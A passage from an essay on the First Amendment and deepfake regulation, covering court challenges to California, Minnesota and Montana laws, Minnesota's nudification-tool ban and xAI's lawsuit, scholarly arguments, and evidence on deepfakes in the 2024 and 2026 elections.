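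The best-known American election deepfake shows why this exception is appealing and why it is hard to draft. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for the November election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, but in 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

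Mendez cited the call as an example of a legitimate concern for California. A law on voting mechanics that covered only false statements about time and place might miss it, because the call gave no wrong date or polling place. It misled people by implying that voting in the primary would use up their vote in November, and above all by pretending that the advice came from Biden. A legislature would therefore also need to cover impersonation intended to keep people from voting. Such a law would not cover the Harris parody, because Kohls was not telling anyone to stay home. The fine supports Kosseff's preference for existing law, but the acquittal shows that existing law can leave even a blatant forgery without a criminal penalty.

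### Minnesota and Montana

By the end of 2025, at least 28 states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and the few court rulings on them have been mixed. Minnesota's law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes before an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator.

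In January 2025, a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. She found that Kohls lacked standing because he labeled his videos as parody, so the law did not arguably apply to them. She also found that Franson had waited too long to sue, which suggested that Franson did not need emergency relief. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, also ruled against them on standing and delay. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional.

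The social network X brought a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Fortune he was "almost positive" that the law would be struck down. He argued that the threat of criminal penalties gives platforms a reason to delete anything that might be a deepfake, including lawful posts. FindLaw reports that in December 2025 a judge held that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim, while its First Amendment claim survived but was on hold. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution.

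A law can therefore remain in force because courts find that nobody before them is entitled to challenge it yet. Such a law can still have the chilling effects that concern Kosseff. A cautious platform may delete a post because of a statute that prosecutors never use, and without a prosecution, a court may never review the statute.

Montana took a milder approach and required disclaimers on election deepfakes. In September 2026, a court blocked the law, but only for the plaintiffs who had challenged it. Stewart and Littau had expected mandatory labels to be the part of the new state laws most likely to survive, but that looks less certain after the California and Montana rulings.

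### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban online services from offering tools that generate fake nude images of real people. States had mostly punished people who made or shared such images, and MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the new law as part of a shift toward regulating the tools. The law covers tools that let a user create a realistic image of an identifiable person showing an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

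The state names Grok Imagine, the image generator made by Musk's company xAI, as one of the products the law covers. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images within 11 days of a new editing feature's release, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. xAI says its tool has "rigorous protections" against such images and has sued users it says evaded them.

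| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 7 | Minnesota enacts the law; 197 legislators vote for it and one against |
| July 27 | xAI sues, claiming a violation of the First Amendment |
| July 31 | Judge Donovan Frank denies a temporary restraining order |
| August 1 | The law takes effect |
| September 4 | Frank denies a preliminary injunction |
| October 2 | The Eighth Circuit grants xAI an injunction during its appeal |

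The October order put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is little indication of how the judges will eventually rule.

Frank's reasons mostly concerned timing. In *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), he noted that xAI had asked for emergency relief nearly three months after the law was signed, and he cited the earlier ruling against Kohls and Franson on the same point. In September he added that the public interest favored the state "steeply," since xAI did not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in curbing the images. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Saturday Rewind* that the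 Trump administration's Justice Department had by then filed a statement effectively supporting xAI.

Kosseff told MPR News that Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California did, because California was restricting political speech. He called Minnesota's goal noble and said nobody disputes that governments may regulate intimate images of children. His general argument also applies less well to fake nude images, which humiliate their subjects even if everyone who sees them knows they are fake. Counterspeech, the remedy he and Mendez preferred for the Harris parody, would do almost nothing to repair that harm.

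He objects to how the law is drafted. It applies even if the person depicted consented, unlike most laws on intimate images. The Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* describes xAI's complaint that the law covers even images created by the person they depict. The law's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, and it has no exception for satire, even of public officials. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) also calls the ban "very badly drafted."

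Kosseff's most serious objection is that the law imposes strict liability, regardless of what the company knew or intended. A company could owe half a million dollars for an image it had tried to prevent. xAI argues that it cannot afford to offer the tool in Minnesota on those terms, and withdrawing it would stop people from making lawful images with it as well as abusive ones. The chilling-effect argument applies more directly here than it did to deliberate liars, because the law penalizes even companies that take precautions.

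In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (November 4, 2026), Kosseff writes that the dispute stems from "a very real online harm" and may soon clarify some of the limits on regulating AI. The appeal could settle what state of mind a company must have before it is liable. Minnesota could meet most of his objections by exempting consensual images, narrowing the definition of an intimate part and requiring proof that the company knew of the abuse or recklessly ignored it. The law would have to cover recklessness because requiring actual knowledge would reward companies for not checking what their tools produce.

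## The case for stronger regulation and the evidence on harm and counterspeech

Better drafting could resolve most of Kosseff's complaints about Minnesota's nudification ban. Supporters of election deepfake laws think better drafting can save those laws too. They rarely address Kosseff. Most respond to the courts or to the general view that more speech cures false speech, and some wrote before his book came out. Their best arguments still apply to his position because they build on kinds of liability he accepts.

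### Fabricated evidence

In *Make America Fake Again?*, a 2024 student note in the *Fordham Law Review*, Loewenstein calls deepfakes "self-authenticating," a term borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A listener who hears a claim that a candidate took a bribe can ask for proof, but a realistic video of the candidate pocketing the money looks like proof.

She contrasts them with ordinary campaign trickery. In 2020 Joe Biden's campaign cut a speech by Donald Trump so that he seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax, and Trump's campaign removed a microphone and some trees from a photograph so that Biden seemed to be hiding in his basement. Anyone could expose these edits by finding the original, but a fully generated video has no original to find.

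The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, used the same point against *Alvarez* in supporting California's AB 2839 in court. The Supreme Court could recommend a public list of Medal of Honor recipients, but EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) points out that no government could keep a record of everything every candidate has said and done, and that trying would be legally suspect. EPIC also cites a 2021 experiment in which people could not reliably detect deepfakes but thought they could.

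This is a good reason not to treat *Alvarez* as proof that counterspeech works against deepfakes. A candidate can still deny the event and show where she was that day, and reporters can look for witnesses. Voters must then decide whom to believe, and a politician caught in a genuine recording can exploit the same doubt by calling it fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. A ban on deepfakes would not stop anyone from making that excuse, but if it made fakes rarer, the excuse might become less believable.

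### Corrections that come too late

In his 1927 opinion in *Whitney v. California*, the classic defense of counterspeech, Justice Brandeis recommended it "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. EPIC argues that there often isn't enough time. The defendants in *Abrams* distributed about 5,000 leaflets, some by throwing them out of a window. By contrast, a single post in October 2024 of a Russian-made video that falsely showed someone destroying Pennsylvania ballots drew hundreds of thousands of views within hours. EPIC also cites a study of Twitter in which falsehoods were 70 percent more likely than the truth to be retweeted and reached 1,500 people six times as fast. Because recommendation algorithms favor material similar to what a user already likes, they may also keep the correction from the people who saw the falsehood.

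The Twitter figures measure sharing, not belief. US intelligence agencies had publicly identified the Pennsylvania video as a Russian fake by October 25, 11 days before the election. EPIC's argument is much stronger for a fake released on the last night of a campaign. Loewenstein imagines a video in which a candidate drops out and endorses someone else. A correction the next afternoon would not help people who had already voted.

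But a prosecution or a lawsuit takes longer than a correction. A judge could quickly order the video's removal, but Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI?* (2025), warn that courts treat such orders as prior restraints, presume them unconstitutional, and have been especially reluctant to allow them against political speech. A ban would therefore have to work mainly by deterrence, which might stop a campaign consultant but probably not a Russian intelligence officer.

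### Lies that injure democratic institutions

The constitutional scholar Deborah Pearlstein (2022) argues in *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment* that the law already has room for stronger regulation. She objects to the idea that the government may punish lies only when they injure particular people. Perjury is a crime because it corrupts the judgments of courts. More than 100 federal statutes punish false statements in matters that concern federal agencies. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on political campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, even though that speech need not be false.

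Pearlstein uses the term "democracy harms" for the injuries these rules aim to prevent. They include damage to elections, to how government institutions function and, less directly, to the public's belief that constitutional government exists. She finds it perverse that American law openly recognizes harm to a politician's reputation as a reason to restrict speech but has no name for harm to an election.

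The obvious worry is that a law against democracy harms could repeat the Sedition Act of 1798, which officials used against their critics. Pearlstein answers that the act protected the reputations of people in power, whereas the new law would require proof that the speaker intended to disrupt some function of government. Federal prosecutors have already charged Russians accused of interfering in the 2016 election under a similar theory, conspiracy to obstruct the government's lawful functions by deceit. Pearlstein asks whether prosecutors could also charge Americans who organize a campaign of lies about vote counts.

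Her argument is persuasive where the disruption is concrete, as when someone sends voters to the wrong polling place. It is much more dangerous where the supposed harm is a loss of public confidence, because a losing candidate who honestly alleges fraud also reduces confidence. Kosseff expects a government to prosecute its opponents in that situation.

Pearlstein responds to general distrust of officials by pointing out that judges, agencies and legislatures decide contested facts every day, under burdens of proof and standards of causation that limit their discretion. She thinks the Supreme Court should adopt similar standards for speech cases instead of pretending that it never balances harms against benefits. She wrote a year before Kosseff's book appeared, but her proposal meets his objection to ad hoc balancing, because judges applying fixed standards of proof would not be deciding each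 case by personal preference.

Those standards do not exist yet. The *Alvarez* plurality demanded a direct causal link between the restriction and the injury, but in *Burson* the Court accepted a "widespread and time-tested consensus." Pearlstein does not claim to have shown that criminal penalties for election disinformation are necessary. She lists milder alternatives, such as support for the traditional press and antitrust action against media monopolies, and admits that corrections and labels may entrench false beliefs. She also notes that platforms subject to European hate speech laws have deleted far more than the laws required.

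### Drafting a ban that could survive

Loewenstein is more confident and defends the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. She argues that the bill punishes more than falsity. She compares a deepfake advertisement to fraud, because it deceives voters to gain an advantage, and to defamation, because whoever made it must have known it was fake. The defamation comparison works for the person who made the advertisement, but someone who reposted it may not have known it was fake.

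She also relies on the law professor Rebecca Green, who argues that partisan abuse is less likely if officials examine a speaker's intent rather than the truth of a political claim. Officials would still have to decide whether a video was deceptive or a joke, and California's lawyers could not say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody.

Loewenstein proposes three changes to the bill. The most useful, taken from Michigan's law, would require intent to make voters believe the depicted event really happened. Unlike AB 2839's malice requirement, this would protect parodists, because someone who expects the audience to get the joke does not intend this kind of deception.

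Her second change would limit the ban to a fixed period before an election. She cites *Citizens United*, where the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules that applied in such a period. But the Court also struck down a ban on corporate political spending that applied in the same period, and Stewart and Littau therefore conclude that a time limit is unlikely to make a ban constitutional. Her third change would have an independent agency such as the Federal Election Commission enforce the ban, which would at least keep enforcement decisions away from prosecutors who belong to one party.

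The election-law scholar Richard Hasen, whom Loewenstein cites, considers protecting elections from distortion by deepfakes a compelling government interest. Judge Mendez accepted that interest and still ruled against California, so the harder question is whether a ban is necessary. Loewenstein concedes that deepfake advertisements had apparently not yet influenced an election. She relies on what they might do, which is a weak basis for a restriction that must meet the plurality's demand for a direct causal link.

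EPIC instead argued that people who want a court to strike down a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, a test it took from the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). California had never enforced AB 2839, so both sides were guessing how it would work. EPIC described uses of the law that it thought were plainly valid, but offered no opinion on Christopher Kohls's own videos.

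A fake video of an election official giving false voting information resembles the crime of impersonating a government officer. EPIC compared a fake of a candidate to misappropriation, the civil wrong of using another person's name or likeness for one's own benefit. The benefit need not be money. In 1924, a Washington State court issued an injunction against a political party that had falsely implied a candidate's endorsement, and in 1941 an Oregon court held a business liable for signing a man's name to a letter urging a veto.

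Mendez ruled against California four months after EPIC filed its brief. The comparison with misappropriation is still difficult for Kosseff, because he accepts established forms of liability, and a candidate whose face and voice someone has copied is an identifiable victim. But the comparison supports a narrower law than California's. Misappropriation gives a claim to the person depicted, while AB 2839 let anyone who received the video sue, which EPIC admitted was broader. A statute that allowed only the impersonated candidate to sue, and only over videos meant to pass as real, would avoid the worst features of AB 2839.

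### Labels as a middle position

Most state laws on political deepfakes require people who use them to disclose it, but do not prohibit them, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Stewart and Littau argue that labels are legally defensible because they leave the speech available and, unlike campaign finance disclosure, do not expose anyone's name to possible reprisals. The penalties can be small, as in Michigan, which fines advertisers up to $250 for a first violation and up to $1,000 for later ones. In Idaho, a prominent label is a defense against a lawsuit.

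A mandatory label is still compelled speech, and the rulings in California and Montana show that judges may reject one even though it is milder than a ban. Both sides also raise practical objections. Stewart and Littau doubt that malicious users would comply, and they repeat another scholar's warning that a forger could release the genuine video labeled "manipulated" alongside an unlabeled fake. Loewenstein rejects labels as too weak, since voters may not notice them, may assume anything unlabeled is real, or may be influenced by what they saw even after learning it was fake. If she is right about the last point, a label could satisfy the First Amendment but do little to protect the candidate depicted.

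Stewart and Littau would prefer that AI companies put digital watermarks in the images they generate, so that platforms can detect and label them. This would spare political speakers having to label their own work. Companies have begun to do this voluntarily, which fits Kosseff's preference for remedies without penalties. But they lack a common standard, and people may get around the watermarks, for example by taking a screenshot.

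### What happened in the 2024 elections

Mchangama and Kosseff think much of the demand for regulation comes from "elite panic," in which leaders exaggerate the danger of speech they cannot control. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, a vice president of the European Commission said that deepfakes of politicians could be "an atomic bomb" for voter preferences. In September the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reviewed AI disinformation in the European, French and British elections and found "no clear evidence" that it had affected large-scale voter attitudes or results. Mchangama and Kosseff also cite a 2023 study based on repeated surveys, which found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russia's 2016 influence campaign and changes in Americans' attitudes or votes.

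These findings are good evidence against predictions of catastrophe but weaker evidence against regulation, because Europe had not relied on counterspeech alone. The European Union had banned Russian state media, and before the vote the Commission pressed platforms to act and sent out crisis units. Mchangama and Kosseff regard such measures as an overreaction, but elections held under them are not evidence of what would have happened without them.

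In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every use of AI in that year's elections recorded by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One California candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that similar material would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars per case to make without AI, such as by hiring an actor or a video editor. They also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes," made with ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

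This supports Kosseff's view that regulators are focusing on the wrong thing. A law limited to AI would miss most fakes, and Loewenstein herself thinks a law covering all doctored media would probably be too broad to survive. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation succeeds mainly among people who already agree with it, so making it easier to produce changes little. Their argument is close to Kosseff's case for reducing demand for falsehood.

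Their method has limits, which they partly acknowledge. The database may be missing many deepfakes, and it would not include one that fooled everyone. They measured intent and cost, not the effect on voters. Their cost estimates are also per fake, and a few hundred dollars each adds up for someone who wants to make thousands of videos.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), the broadest review, explains that large effects were unlikely because it is hard to change anyone's vote by any method. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed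 at 2 million persuadable voters affected turnout only slightly.

A deepfake that conceals its origin might be more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement, which voters know comes from someone who wants their vote. Even if the average effect is near zero, a rare fake could also decide a close local race in its last hours. Nobody could confirm that it had, because the election can't be rerun without the fake. Still, the evidence places the burden on supporters of a ban, who under strict scrutiny must prove that a problem exists, not merely that one is possible.

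### Whether corrections work

Research on counterspeech gives Kosseff less support. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Corrections are therefore not useless, but a candidate harmed by a deepfake may not win back lost support when voters learn the truth. This matters less if the deepfake changed few votes to begin with, so Kosseff's position depends more on lies having little effect than on corrections being effective.

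AI systems might make corrections easier to get. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, ran between February and August 2026. Popular chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it. The first result is encouraging for Kosseff, although the tests did not measure whether users believed the chatbots' answers. The second supports EPIC's claim that deepfakes are harder to answer than ordinary falsehoods, because a voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may get a wrong answer.

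Kosseff also wants officials to correct falsehoods publicly, but they can do that only if they know what is circulating. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the midterms. Counterspeech may be unavailable in practice if nobody is organized to provide it, even if it is the less restrictive alternative in legal theory.

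### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI more openly in 2026. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described attack ads whose images included defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) discussed a deepfake involving the Texas politicians Ken Paxton and James Talarico, and reported experts' concern that voters would begin to doubt genuine footage. Both articles, published before the November vote, establish that deepfakes had become part of campaigning, but not that deepfakes changed any results.

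Ahmed also recounts a foreign operation that OpenAI stopped. In October the company reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Kosseff could cite this as a success for private action. His critics could reply that legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories, and that the public learned of the operation only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

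Studies of voting also miss some of the harm. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden, who directs the Brennan Center's work on elections, says that misinformation, including AI-supported conspiracy theories, has exposed election officials to threats of violence. A lie that drives experienced officials out of their jobs damages later elections even if it never changes a vote. Pearlstein wants the law to recognize this kind of injury to institutions. Kosseff's approach would be to prosecute the people who make the threats, which are already illegal, and to rebut the lie that provoked them.
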